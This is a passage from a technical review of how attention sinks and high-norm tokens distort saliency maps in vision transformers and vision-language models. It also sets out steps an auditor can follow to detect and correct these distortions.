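One might expect long vectors to get large scores, but normalisation prevents it. Attention uses *x* only after dividing it by its root mean square (or standard deviation), so doubling *x* doubles the divisor and the normalised vector stays the same. If *y* depends on the token only through that normalised vector, stretching *x* has no effect on *y*. The gradient along *x* is then zero, and so is *s*(*x*), whatever the token's norm and however much it matters. (Real models add a tiny constant to the divisor, which we can ignore.)

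Patch tokens entering the last layer of an encoder that classifies from [CLS] are in this situation. In earlier layers, the skip connection also carries a token into its own later vector, so its score needn't be zero. But the score then partly reflects the balance between the old vector and later updates, which isn't what someone reading the saliency map wants to know.

Many saliency maps use only the size of the gradient. If *y* is the first entry of a vector after root-mean-square normalisation, its gradient with respect to the original first entry is 0.384 for (1, −2, 2, 4) and 0.020 for (1, −2, 2, 100). The same small change to the first entry therefore has about a nineteenth of the effect on *y* in the longer vector. Other things being equal, a plain gradient map understates high-norm tokens, whereas an attention map tends to overstate them.

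Attention puts a further limit on the gradient. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, derive a bound for the last layer of a language model. If *j* is a text position and *s* an image token, then under mild assumptions

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_L(j)}{\partial h_{L-1}(s)} \right\rVert \le C\,\alpha_{js}$$

where *C* is a constant. An image token that receives almost no attention therefore can't have a large gradient there. The reverse doesn't follow, since a token with a great deal of attention may still have a small one.

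Even so, an empty sink can have a noticeable gradient. Let *o* be the output of a head, *z*ₛ the attention score of the sink, and α*ₛ* its weight. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_s} = \alpha_s (v_s - o)$$

If the sink's value *v*ₛ is close to zero and its weight is 0.5, the derivative of the output *o* with respect to the sink's score is about −0.5*o*. Raising the score shrinks the output by taking attention from the other tokens. A gradient map can therefore mark an empty sink because of this real effect on the output, even though the effect has nothing to do with what the patch shows.

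Grad-CAM, an older method designed for convolutional networks, uses the raw entries of the patch vectors. In a vision transformer, with *N* patches, the score of patch *i* is

$$M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar{g}_k\, x_{i,k}\Big), \qquad \bar{g}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

Grad-CAM multiplies each token's activations by gradients averaged over all patches, sums the results and uses ReLU to set negative totals to zero, so a large norm can directly affect a token's score. Suppose the average gradient in one dimension is 0.001, an ordinary token has the value 1 there, and an outlier has a massive activation of 500. That dimension adds 0.001 to the ordinary token's score and 0.5 to the outlier's. Normalisation may make the outlier's own gradient much smaller than 0.001, but Grad-CAM uses the average instead. In the ViT-Tiny test, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no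 better than a random order, but a model that small may have no outliers to explain the result.

### Relevance from attention gradients

Another family of methods takes the gradient with respect to the attention weights themselves. The output of a head for token *i* is the sum of α*ᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*), where *f*(*xⱼ*) is the transformed value of token *j*. If *gᵢ* is the gradient of the model's output with respect to that sum, then

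$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

The attention weight has dropped out. What remains is the part of the value vector that points in the direction that would raise *y*. A relevance method that Hila Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2021 multiplies this gradient by the weight again, keeps the positive part, averages it over heads, and accumulates it through the layers:

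$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R, \qquad \bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big]$$

Each entry of ∇*A* ⊙ *A* equals *gᵢ* · α*ᵢⱼ f*(*xⱼ*), the token's contribution measured along the direction that matters for the answer. This seems to be the best justified of the formulas here. A sink with a large weight and a tiny value correctly scores close to zero. Because *f* takes the normalised vector, the raw norm doesn't directly affect the score.

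The method has two weaknesses that matter for sinks. First, a sink with a large value can get a high score even if that value is the same for every image and so carries no information about the one being explained. Second, the method drops negative parts, so contributions that cancel in the model don't cancel in the map. If one head adds 1 and another subtracts 1, the token's total contribution is zero, but the map shows an average of 0.5.

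*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. At every layer of the language model, it applies the logit lens to the position producing the next word, takes the score of the word the model chose, and computes that score's gradient with respect to the attention on each image token. It then weights each head by its largest gradient on an image token minus its largest gradient on a text token, or by zero if the difference is negative. For LLaVA, keeping only positive gradients and using all layers instead of only the last raised the maps' overlap with objects from 24.54 to 36.34.

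Bousselham and colleagues also compared DEX-AR maps with raw attention maps by eye. Only the attention maps had bright spots on empty background. They conclude that the tokens at those spots are sinks that "do not causally drive the decision" for a particular word. The formula would produce this difference for tokens with small value vectors, so the maps are good evidence that these tokens' values are small or point in irrelevant directions. But nobody removed the tokens, so the comparison isn't evidence about causes. The softmax derivative above also shows that a sink can affect the output through its score even when its value is zero. A gradient that treats each weight as independent of the others misses this effect.

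The head weighting could go wrong for the other kind of sink, which has a large value. The weighting uses the largest gradient on any image token, so a single sink of this kind could determine a head's weight. *CAPA* found such tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

There seems to be no published test of rollout, gradient or relevance methods on the same encoder with and without registers. Darcet and colleagues show maps of attention, patch vectors and norms for three encoders, and all three kinds of map became cleaner with registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* adds attention maps from a vision-language model. We can therefore only infer from the formulas how much registers would improve these untested methods. Grad-CAM would probably improve the most, and Chefer-style relevance less.

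### Token Activation Map

Li and colleagues start from the final vectors of the image tokens. To explain a word in the answer, they multiply each image token's vector *Fⱼ* by the output weights *w* of that word and keep positive results:

$$A_j = \max(0,\, F_j \cdot w)$$

This method again uses the logit lens, here to score one word at every position, and then makes two corrections. One corrects for earlier words. When a model has just written "plate", its map for "fork" tends to highlight the plate as well, so the method subtracts a weighted mixture of the maps for earlier words, with the size of the subtraction chosen by least squares.

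The other correction targets isolated bright spots, which Li and colleagues connect with attention sinks and missing registers. They note that the spots persist even though the text at the start of the prompt can already absorb spare attention. Their filter sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window of tokens and takes an average that gives most weight to those near the median. If eight tokens score 0.1 and one scores 9, the result is about 0.55, so most of the spot is removed.

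The filter suppresses the bright spot without distinguishing an empty attention sink on a blank wall from a single patch that shows a distant bird. It would also do little about a high-norm token with an ordinary saliency score.

Li and colleagues scored the maps by combining two measures: the overlap with the object for nouns, and the share of the image that stays dark for words like "the". On COCO captions, correcting the maps raised the combined score from 30.2% to 38.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 29.4% to 40.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Much of the gain came from darker maps for words like "the". In Qwen2-VL-7B, the dark share for these words rose from 42.4% to 71.9%, while overlap with objects rose only from 22.5% to 28.1%.

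These scores test whether a map looks right to a person, not whether it is faithful. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* argues in its supplement that faithfulness tests don't work for models that write text, because hiding part of the image changes what the model writes and the original word may never appear. Bousselham and colleagues avoided this problem on ImageNet pictures by keeping the original answer fixed and using perplexity to measure how probable it was after each change. Hiding the regions that DEX-AR marked in LLaVA-1.5 affected the answer's probability more than hiding the regions that Token Activation Map marked (2.31 against 1.82, where higher is better).

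Maps of this kind have a more basic problem. Image tokens come before the question, so their vectors don't change as the model writes. In "a gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", the uncorrected map for "cat" is the same for both occurrences of the word. As Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out, the answer comes from the text positions, and the last layer's image vectors play no part in it. A map made from those vectors shows which words the image tokens resemble, but it can't directly show what the model used to produce the answer.

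### Hiding pixels and deleting tokens

Hiding a patch's pixels and deleting its token after the encoder can give opposite results once information has moved between tokens. For a token on plain background, we would expect the following:

| What the token does | Hiding its pixels | Deleting it after the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Describes its own patch | The patch's detail is lost | The detail is lost, apart from copies in other tokens |
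| Stores a summary of the image | Little change, since a summary can form elsewhere | The summary is lost, unless other tokens hold it too |
| Absorbs spare attention | Little change | Little change, if the attention has somewhere else to go |

Hiding pixels can itself change where outliers form. When Kim and colleagues blacked out the background, SigLIP's outliers were larger and appeared in earlier layers.

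Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, show that information about an image can move out of the image tokens and into other tokens inside a language model. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs and blocked attention to the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards. A language model then compared the objects in the new descriptions with those in the original descriptions. Blocking attention to the image tokens after layer 40 hardly changed the descriptions. By this test, no image token matters after layer 40, even though the descriptions are still entirely about the image.

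The information had moved to the tokens of the request, "describe the image". When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the answer, but not the request, from attending to the image at any layer, the model still named many of the main objects. The agreement score was 0.4, compared with about 0.8 when blocking began too late to make a difference. When they blocked the request from attending to the image instead, the score fell to zero, even though the answer could still attend to every image token. That may partly be because the model had never processed a request without image information in it, so the result doesn't prove that the model needs the summary in the request.

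Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA keeps information about an object at the object's own position or in high-norm tokens elsewhere. They chose simple COCO photographs with one small object of interest, covering about 2% to 4% of the image, and kept only those in which the model recognised the object normally but not after they painted noise over it. Then they replaced some image tokens with an average token and counted how often a correct answer became wrong.

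| Tokens replaced in LLaVA-1.5 | Average number | Description | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 5 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Highest integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
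| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neo and colleagues conclude that object information sits at the object's position and not mainly in high-norm tokens. The comparison between those two rows is uneven because it sets 12.6 tokens against 3.1. Ablating the high-norm tokens did slightly more damage than ablating five random tokens, which is a fairer comparison.

That difference is probably too small to mean much. All the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions correspond to whole numbers out of 39, or out of 41 for random tokens. This suggests they come from about forty photographs rather than the full set of 4,318. If so, 5.1% is two photographs. A related model, LLaVA-Phi, showed a similar pattern, apparently with more photographs. Replacing high-norm tokens spoiled 7.6% of its descriptions, compared with 3.7% for five random tokens and 47.5% for the object tokens.

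The choice of photographs also favours local information. Neo and colleagues removed every case in which the model could guess the object from its surroundings, and those are the cases where a summary of the scene would help most. Their result is good evidence that LLaVA doesn't depend on high-norm tokens to recognise a small object, but much weaker evidence about whether it depends on them for questions that need an overview.

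In the table, the 40 tokens with the highest integrated gradients mattered less than the 33 tokens on and around the object, so the object's location was a better guide to the important tokens than the gradients were.

### Reading a patch token as words

The logit lens assigns a word to each image token, which people naturally read as a label for the patch. If a token on a blank wall in a photograph of a cat holds a summary of the whole image, the lens may produce "cat" for that patch, even though the cat is elsewhere. Someone checking the model for hallucinations might then conclude that it detects a cat on the wall.

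Neo and colleagues found something like this in a photograph of apples. Number words, possibly a count of the apples, appeared at background positions. When the researchers replaced those tokens with the average token before the language model, the model's description didn't change, and the number words reappeared in the same places. The language model must therefore have produced them there, presumably by attending to other image tokens. So when a background token contains global content, the encoder didn't necessarily store it there.

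A token's norm can also affect comparisons of the lens's probabilities between positions, unless one normalises the vectors first. It doesn't affect which word scores highest at a single position. If two words score 2 and 1 at one token, softmax gives the first word 73%. A vector ten times as long in the same direction gives scores of 20 and 10, and the first word gets more than 99.99%. Normalising removes the effect of length, but massive activations can still dominate a token's direction and so the choice of word, as probably happened with the "igh" that Fan and colleagues got.

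When the logit lens produces nonsense, the token may still hold something readable. The lens uses the model's output matrix, which predicts the next word, a task that doesn't suit image patches well. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead compare image tokens with words in context. They ran almost three million short descriptions of image regions through the language model and stored vectors for the words at several layers. For each image token, their method finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. A patch showing a clock tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

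GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five words fitted, and it agreed with human annotators 84.4% of the time. Across 15 vision-language models and many layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with this method, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input vocabulary. The logit lens's low average mostly reflects early layers, as it did much better in late layers, reaching 60% to 80% for some models.

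The 68% includes some tokens that don't describe their own patch, because the judge accepted three kinds of match: concrete words for things visible in the marked region, abstract words for related ideas, and "global" words for things elsewhere in the image. The global words, around 11% to 16% of the matches, are the ones that would mislead a reader of patch labels. Some of them may be matches by chance, since it is fairly easy to find a match between five candidate words and a whole photograph. One model scored about 12% after only 100 steps of training, when its image tokens could not have meant much.

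Krojer and colleagues also measured norms inside the language model, where image tokens often had norms 10 to 100 times as large as those of text tokens. They examined the image token with the largest norm in each of nine models and found that its entries followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. These tokens had large norms because all their entries were large, whereas massive activations are confined to a few dimensions. The nine models combined frozen language models with newly trained connectors, so LLaVA may differ. Still, a large norm at this stage can simply reflect the scale that a connector has learned.

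Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but components that vectors share can still affect it. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added that in three larger or more heavily trained models, a few stored words were the closest match for most image tokens regardless of the image. Rescaling every dimension by its usual mean and spread removed these false matches, and 50% to 80% of tokens were then interpretable across the layers. They haven't tested whether the content the method finds affects the model's answers.

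### Training tokens to stay with their patches

If image tokens drift away from their patches, one can train them not to. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add a term to the usual training loss that uses boxes drawn around objects. Let *P* be the set of image tokens, *P*′ those inside the box, and *p*(*v* | *s*) the probability that the logit lens gives the object's name *v* at token *s*. The extra loss is

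$$L = -\frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} \log p(v \mid s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \in P \setminus P'} \log\big(1 - p(v \mid s)\big)$$

The first sum rewards tokens inside the box for producing "cat", and the second penalises tokens outside it for producing the same word. The penalty would therefore push a background token that summarises a photograph of a cat to stop encoding the word, or at least to encode it in a form that the lens can't decode.

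The extra loss improved the maps. On RefCOCO, where the task is to outline the object that a phrase describes, overlap rose from 61.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 67.8% with the extra loss for LLaVA-1.5, and from 65.1% to 71.2% for Qwen2.5-VL. Some of this improvement is expected after training on boxes from the same dataset. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki apply the loss to the last layer, whose image vectors the answer doesn't use, so a better map there doesn't necessarily mean that the answer relies on the right patches.

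There are signs that the training did reach further down. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE, which tests whether objects are present, rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. With training on RefCOCO alone, it was 87.9%, compared with 86.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 86.8% for the original model. Accuracy on VQAv2, which tests general question answering, barely changed (80.6% to 80.9%). So keeping tokens close to their patches doesn't seem to make these models worse. The researchers didn't check what happened to high-norm tokens, so we don't know whether the method empties them, moves them or leaves them unchanged.

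### Learned features that move when the crop does

Token norms can affect which features a sparse autoencoder learns, because training minimises squared error. A 10% error on a token of norm 100 adds 100 to the loss, while a 10% error on a token of norm 10 adds 1, so a few high-norm tokens can take up a large part of the dictionary. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids this by subtracting the average vector and scaling every token to length one before training.

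Ro and colleagues' autoencoders reproduce outlier tokens very closely. For CLIP-L/14, the reconstructed outliers had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals, compared with 0.873 for all tokens. But a similarity of 0.999 still leaves an error of about 4.5% of the vector's length. Outliers from different images differ only slightly in direction, so an autoencoder with near-perfect similarity can still lose some of the information that distinguishes one image from another.

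Ro and colleagues again use two crops one patch apart, here to separate features that describe a location from features that describe the whole image. The patches shared by both crops have identical pixels and differ only in grid position and a thin strip of surroundings. A token that describes its own patch should hardly change between the crops.

In a CLIP-L/14 head that usually attends to objects, the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the two crops' maps was 0.80 patch widths for attention on ordinary tokens and 4.40 for attention on outliers. The shared area is 15 patches wide, and a single outlier that jumped to a random place in it would move about 7.8 patches on average, so outliers move a lot between crops, but not necessarily at random.

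The same pattern appeared in three other encoder families. The distances were 0.61 and 6.96 for DINOv2, 0.38 and 5.97 for DeiT3, and 3.75 and 7.18 for SigLIP2. The DINOv2 model was the base version, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no outliers. Ro and colleagues measured norms one layer before the output, and the last layer may shrink them.

This instability matters for patch labels. If shifting a photograph by 14 pixels moves an outlier several patches away, the part of the image under the outlier can't be the reason for its content.

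The Contextual Dependency Score applies the same test to each feature of the autoencoder. Ro and colleagues take the five images in which a feature is strongest, make two crops of each, and map the feature's activation in the shared area. The score is the average distance between the two maps, divided by the diagonal of that area:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(\hat{M}^{(m)}_{j,1},\, \hat{M}^{(m)}_{j,2}\big)$$

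The hats mean that each map is scaled to sum to one. Most features have low scores, with a few separate peaks higher up, and Ro and colleagues set the boundary for global features between the low scores and the peaks. For CLIP-L/14 the boundary is 0.20, or about 4.2 patch widths, so a feature counts as global if it moves about as far as outlier attention does. 4,881 of the 32,768 features are global by this measure.

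The global features activate far more strongly on outliers than on other tokens in all three versions of CLIP. In CLIP-B/16, their average activation was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 elsewhere. This result is partly circular, because the outliers themselves move between crops.

Removing features is a better test of what they do. Ro and colleagues subtracted either the global or the local features from the patch vectors, normalised the result, and trained new linear probes for three tasks. A lower depth error is better.

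| Encoder | Removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | nothing | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16 | global features | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16 | local features | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | nothing | 80.8% | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| CLIP-L/14 | global features | 81.3% | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| CLIP-L/14 | local features | 78.3% | 13.9 | 0.888 |
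| CLIP-L/14-336px | nothing | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | global features | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | local features | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Segmentation requires information about what is where, and it collapses without the local features. This supports the idea that the score separates location-specific information from the rest. But the two groups differ greatly in size. CLIP-L/14 has nearly six times as many local features, and removing more features should do more damage whatever they encode.

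More surprisingly, removing the supposedly global features never hurt classification. One possible explanation is that the probe uses the average of all patch vectors, which a few long outliers can distort, so removing the features that make them long may help for that reason alone. CLIP-L/14 also kept 78.3% accuracy without its local features, so the remaining features must contain a good deal of information about the image's class. Both groups seem to encode the class, which again suggests that the information in outliers largely duplicates information in other tokens.

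CLIP-L/14-336px, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, is the exception. Removing its local features raised classification accuracy more than removing its global features did. When Ro and colleagues removed the global features, its outliers kept fairly high norms, whereas the norms dropped in the other two versions. They also found high norms across much of this model's background, which fits their idea that its outliers share features with their surroundings. For LLaVA, one can't assume that a feature on an outlier is global, or that removing global features will remove the outliers.

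### Features whose cause lies elsewhere

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) use relevance propagation to divide a feature's activation at one token among the patches of the original image, rather than naming the feature from the patches where it is strongest. Because tokens and patches still match at the input, this method doesn't assume that the token represents the patch at its own position.

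Han and colleagues describe a feature in a CLIP encoder that was strongest on a patch of bare floor but was traced to a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They call the feature "Despair" because it appears when spilled pills occur together with a frowning face. A label based only on the strongest patch would have been "floor".

To test the traces, they started with a blank image, put back the patches that a method ranked highest, and measured how much of the feature's activation returned. Patches chosen by relevance propagation restored much more of the activation than the patches where the feature had been strongest, and also more than patches chosen by plain gradients or integrated gradients. Even features that do describe their own patch showed a small gain.

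Han and colleagues then checked by hand whether the cause of each of the first 100 features in each layer lay in the feature's strongest patch. Before layer 9, the only exceptions were features of the [CLS] token. By layer 22, about 14% had their cause somewhere else. This count depends on one group's judgement of a small sample, but it agrees with the general view that attention spreads information more widely in later layers.

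They didn't measure token norms, so we can't tell whether the patch of floor had a high-norm token. The share is close to the 15% of features that Ro and colleagues class as global in CLIP-L/14, but the two groups used different autoencoders and criteria, so this may be a coincidence. If many of the displaced features peak on high-norm tokens, that would be good evidence that those tokens store something about the image. If they mostly peak on ordinary tokens, removing high-norm tokens would leave much of the labelling problem unsolved.

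## How an auditor can detect and correct the error

Before studying an attention map, an auditor should rerun the questions without the image, because the map can't explain an answer that the model also gives without the image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report that LLaVA-RAD, a model for reading chest X-rays, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time.

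If the image does matter, the auditor can work through the steps below. All but the last need access to the model's internals.

### Plot the norms layer by layer

To check whether a model has a separate group of high-norm tokens and where the group forms, an auditor can run a few hundred varied images through the model and plot a histogram of the patch-token norms after each encoder layer, then do the same for the image tokens in the language model. The most important encoder layer is the one that feeds the connector, which is the second-to-last in LLaVA-1.5. Checking only the final layer can mislead, because in some models, such as DINOv2-L, the outlier norms shrink there.

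If the histogram has two peaks, the cutoff belongs in the gap between them, and moving it within the gap should hardly change which tokens it flags. A fixed percentile is no substitute, even in a model with outliers. Flagging the top 2% of norms on a 24 × 24 grid selects about 12 tokens per image, but LLaVA-1.5 has only three to five encoder sinks.

A gap in the norms shows that a group of tokens is distinct, but not what those tokens do. For example, Baxevanakis and colleagues found two clear peaks in PVT-b2, but its highest-norm tokens don't seem to summarise the image. Some models have no gap, and for these the auditor should record that the norm test found nothing and rely on the other tests.

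Inside the language model, the auditor can also use Kang and colleagues' score for large values in the text sink's dimensions, but needs to plot the scores here too to check the cutoff of 20. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) tested the score on Qwen2.5-Omni in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*. In the deeper layers, it flagged most tokens, including some that showed a helicopter when the question was whether one was visible. The stricter rule for massive activations typically flagged one token per layer.

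### Compare keys with the text sink's key

Checking norms misses the strong sinks in Gemma-4, so the auditor should also check which image tokens have keys that point in the same direction as the text sink's key. The text sink isn't always the first token. In InternVL3-8B it is a newline in the system prompt, and in Gemma-4 it is a marker near the start of the prompt. To find it, Zhang and colleagues look for the text token that receives the most attention from the question in a middle layer.

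An auditor can flag an image token if its centred similarity to the text sink is above 0.5. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this flags about seven tokens per image. Four of them receive at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image, and the other three receive 10 to 100 times an equal share. The exact threshold matters little as long as it isn't too low. At 0.3, the test flags 84 tokens.

The key test can miss sinks in early layers. In the first quarter of Gemma-4's layers, the similarity between the sinks' keys and the text sink's key stays below 0.4. At layer 7 of InternVL3.5-2B, one token gets about 150 times an equal share of attention, although its key doesn't resemble the text sink's (similarity −0.03).

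High attention alone is only a reason to test a token further, because flagging every high-attention token would catch real evidence along with these cases. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens that receive more than 100 times an equal share of attention lie on the object the question asks about.

### Change the question, then shift the image

The auditor next asks several unrelated questions about the same image, with answers in different places, and notes which tokens stay bright. The question can change only how much attention each image token gets, so if a token stays bright throughout, its brightness probably has little to do with the question. The auditor should compare maps from several layers, since Song and Yoo found that maps from the middle layers respond to the question much more than early or late ones. The test can raise a false alarm when one object fills the picture and is relevant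 to every question.

An auditor can shift the image to test whether a mark belongs to the content underneath it. For a 24 × 24 grid of 14-pixel patches, the auditor resizes the image to 350 × 350 pixels and cuts two 336 × 336 crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right, which share 23 × 23 patches. When Ro and colleagues did this with the encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, [CLS] attention on outliers moved by 5.2 patch widths on average, compared with 1.5 for other tokens. The standard deviation for outliers was 4.2, so some hardly moved, and one pair of crops isn't enough to show that a token is not an outlier.

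Sinks at fixed grid positions are harder to catch by shifting the picture one patch, because their marks move only one patch relative to the content, which looks like ordinary jitter. *Tango* (2026) describes sinks in the SigLIP encoder that occupy the same positions whatever the input, and traces them to the position embedding. Pixtral's single sink also has a fixed position. Testing an unrelated image helps, because a mark that appears in the same patch for both images doesn't come from either picture.

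### Measure attention and contribution

For each group of flagged tokens, the auditor should report how much attention it receives and how much it adds to the receiving token. Let *I* be the set of image tokens, αⱼ the attention on token *j* averaged over heads, *c*ⱼ the token's contribution summed over heads, and *o* the sum of *c*ⱼ over the whole image. For a group *G*,

$$A_G = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j}, \qquad C_G = \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in G} c_j\big) \cdot o}{o \cdot o}$$

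If every image token belongs to exactly one group, each share adds up to one across the groups. *C* can hide contributions that cancel. If one group adds (0, 5) and another adds (4, −5), the total is (4, 0), and the first group's share is zero even though its vector is longer than the total. The auditor should also report the length of each group's contribution relative to the length of the total, which is 1.25 for the first group.

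Subtracting a group's average contribution over a few hundred images removes what the group adds for every image and leaves what is specific to the image being examined.

These figures describe one layer, and the information behind an answer may have reached the text in an earlier layer. The sinks' share of attention also depends on whether the total includes attention to text. In one example in *VisiPruner* (2025), the image sinks held 5.3% of all attention, including attention to text, and removing them raised the text sinks' share by 5.1 percentage points. The same image sinks could account for a much larger share of the attention on the image alone.

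Attention shares can be useful on their own. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot model whose attention maps over its camera images were unreadable. After the team added register tokens and learned sinks, the maps followed the objects that the robot reached for, and the breakdown of attention by token group became a useful diagnostic.

### Choose a correction

There are four main ways to correct the map.

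| Correction | Access needed | Cost | Change to the model | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide flagged tokens in the picture | Attention weights | Almost none | None | May hide the object itself or leave weaker sinks visible |
| Weight by contribution | Attention weights, values and output matrices | Extra memory and arithmetic | None | Still shows sinks with large constant values |
| Add a test-time register | Encoder activations, which the auditor must be able to edit | One search for the neurons, then one extra token per image | The language model receives different image tokens | Sinks that form in the language model; odd tokens with ordinary norms |
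| Edit keys | Keys in every layer of the language model | One extra run per question | Text tokens attend to different tokens | Gemma-4 and some small models |

Weighting by contribution is a sensible default because the map then describes the run that produced the answer. A test-time register makes sense if the norm plots show outliers in the encoder, and a key edit makes sense if the sinks form in the language model.

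Hiding tokens only partly corrects the error. Zhang and colleagues hid every image token above 100 times an equal share in the upper half of the layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the proportion of images in which the brightest remaining token was on the object from 0% to 20%, compared with 45% when they edited the keys. In InternVL3-8B, which has no strong sinks, hiding tokens lowered the figure from 62% to 50% because it often hid the object.

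In principle, the two methods should give similar pictures. Within a head, the ratio of the weights on two ordinary tokens is

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = e^{z_j - z_k}$$

where *z* is the attention score. The sink's score doesn't appear, so dimming the sink leaves the relative brightness of the others unchanged. The gap between 20% and 45% probably arises because the researchers chose the tokens to hide by attention and the keys to edit by direction, which also catches weaker sinks. Hiding the tokens with aligned keys might therefore work nearly as well as editing them, at almost no cost, but someone would have to test this.

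An edit that affects ordinary tokens changes those ratios too. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) proposes shrinking the part of every visible key that lies along the sink's direction, in heads that attend to the image or the question. This changes how much attention image and question tokens receive relative to one another. A map drawn afterwards no longer shows how the original model divided its attention, though the edit may be a good way to change a model's behaviour.

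The auditor should also avoid editing the text sink. Yoo and colleagues set the largest dimension of the sinks' keys to zero in two models that process video and sound. The sinks stopped attracting attention, but accuracy on the DailyOmni benchmark fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in SALMONN2+. Their rule for finding sinks mainly selects tokens such as the first one, so the edit probably removed the place where spare attention normally goes. Zhang and colleagues' edit avoids this by changing only image tokens.

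### Check that the answers stay the same

A test-time register or a key edit can change the answers, and then the new map describes a different model. The auditor should compare answers before and after on questions like those under audit. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since some answers can become right while others become wrong. Two better measures are the percentage of identical answers and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions for the next token:

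$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the probabilities of token *w* before and after the edit. The divergence is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged. For the first token of the answer, Zhang and colleagues' key edit gave divergences from 0.001 to 0.004 in the four models where it worked well. In Gemma-4-12B it was 0.531, although accuracy fell only from 68% to 65%.

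The auditor also needs to know how much the results vary without an edit. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 68% in one unedited run and 66% in another, so a two-point drop in its score means little. For long answers, the comparison should cover the whole text, in case small differences build up. Zhang and colleagues followed chains of reasoning of up to 192 tokens in InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral, and the divergence stayed at a few thousandths per token.

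Passing this check doesn't make the map faithful. Several different maps of the same model could pass it.

### Change the image itself

In the last step, the auditor tests the explanation directly by hiding the region that the map highlights, rerunning the model, and comparing the effect with that of hiding other regions of the same size.

To measure how much each part of an X-ray mattered to a model's answer, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided the image into 256 squares, greyed them out one at a time, and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. The correlation between raw attention and this measure was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B, a medical model, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It was +0.14 for LLaVA-RAD, but hiding parts of the image barely affected that model's answers, so the correlation means little. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation for MedGemma was +0.06. Attention in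 these models seems almost unrelated to importance.

Sinks may be part of the reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged raw attention over heads and a range of middle layers. The brightest point in Qwen3-VL's maps never fell inside the area radiologists outlined, much as Zhang and colleagues found at the layer where the model's sinks are strongest. But integrated gradients, which don't use attention weights as scores, did no better than attention for MedGemma (−0.28 against −0.26 when the direction of the change was ignored). Removing the sinks therefore probably wouldn't make these maps faithful.

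Their controls are worth copying. MedGemma's attention covered 3.7% of the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, compared with 4.2% of a shifted box and 5.2% of a box far away. Without those comparisons, the 3.7% would mean little. They also ran the localisation tests on two ordinary X-ray classifiers, and both passed, so the tests can detect a map that points to the right place.

How the auditor hides a region can affect the result. For example, black paint made SigLIP's outliers larger, so it may create some of the tokens the auditor is trying to rule out. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot models, uses several fills, including black and a coarse mosaic, and interprets each drop in performance relative to the region and the fill.

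Software can choose the regions when there are too many images to mark by hand. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a program that takes the main noun from the question, finds the object with one vision model and outlines it with another. If the program finds nothing, it alters the whole image instead. It did this in under 3% of cases on two benchmarks but in about 19% on HallusionBench, mostly with charts. The auditor should count such cases separately, since they show only that some part of the image matters.

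Hiding one region can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two signs is enough for the answer, hiding only one doesn't change the answer, so the auditor has to hide both.

### Report a separate non-local part

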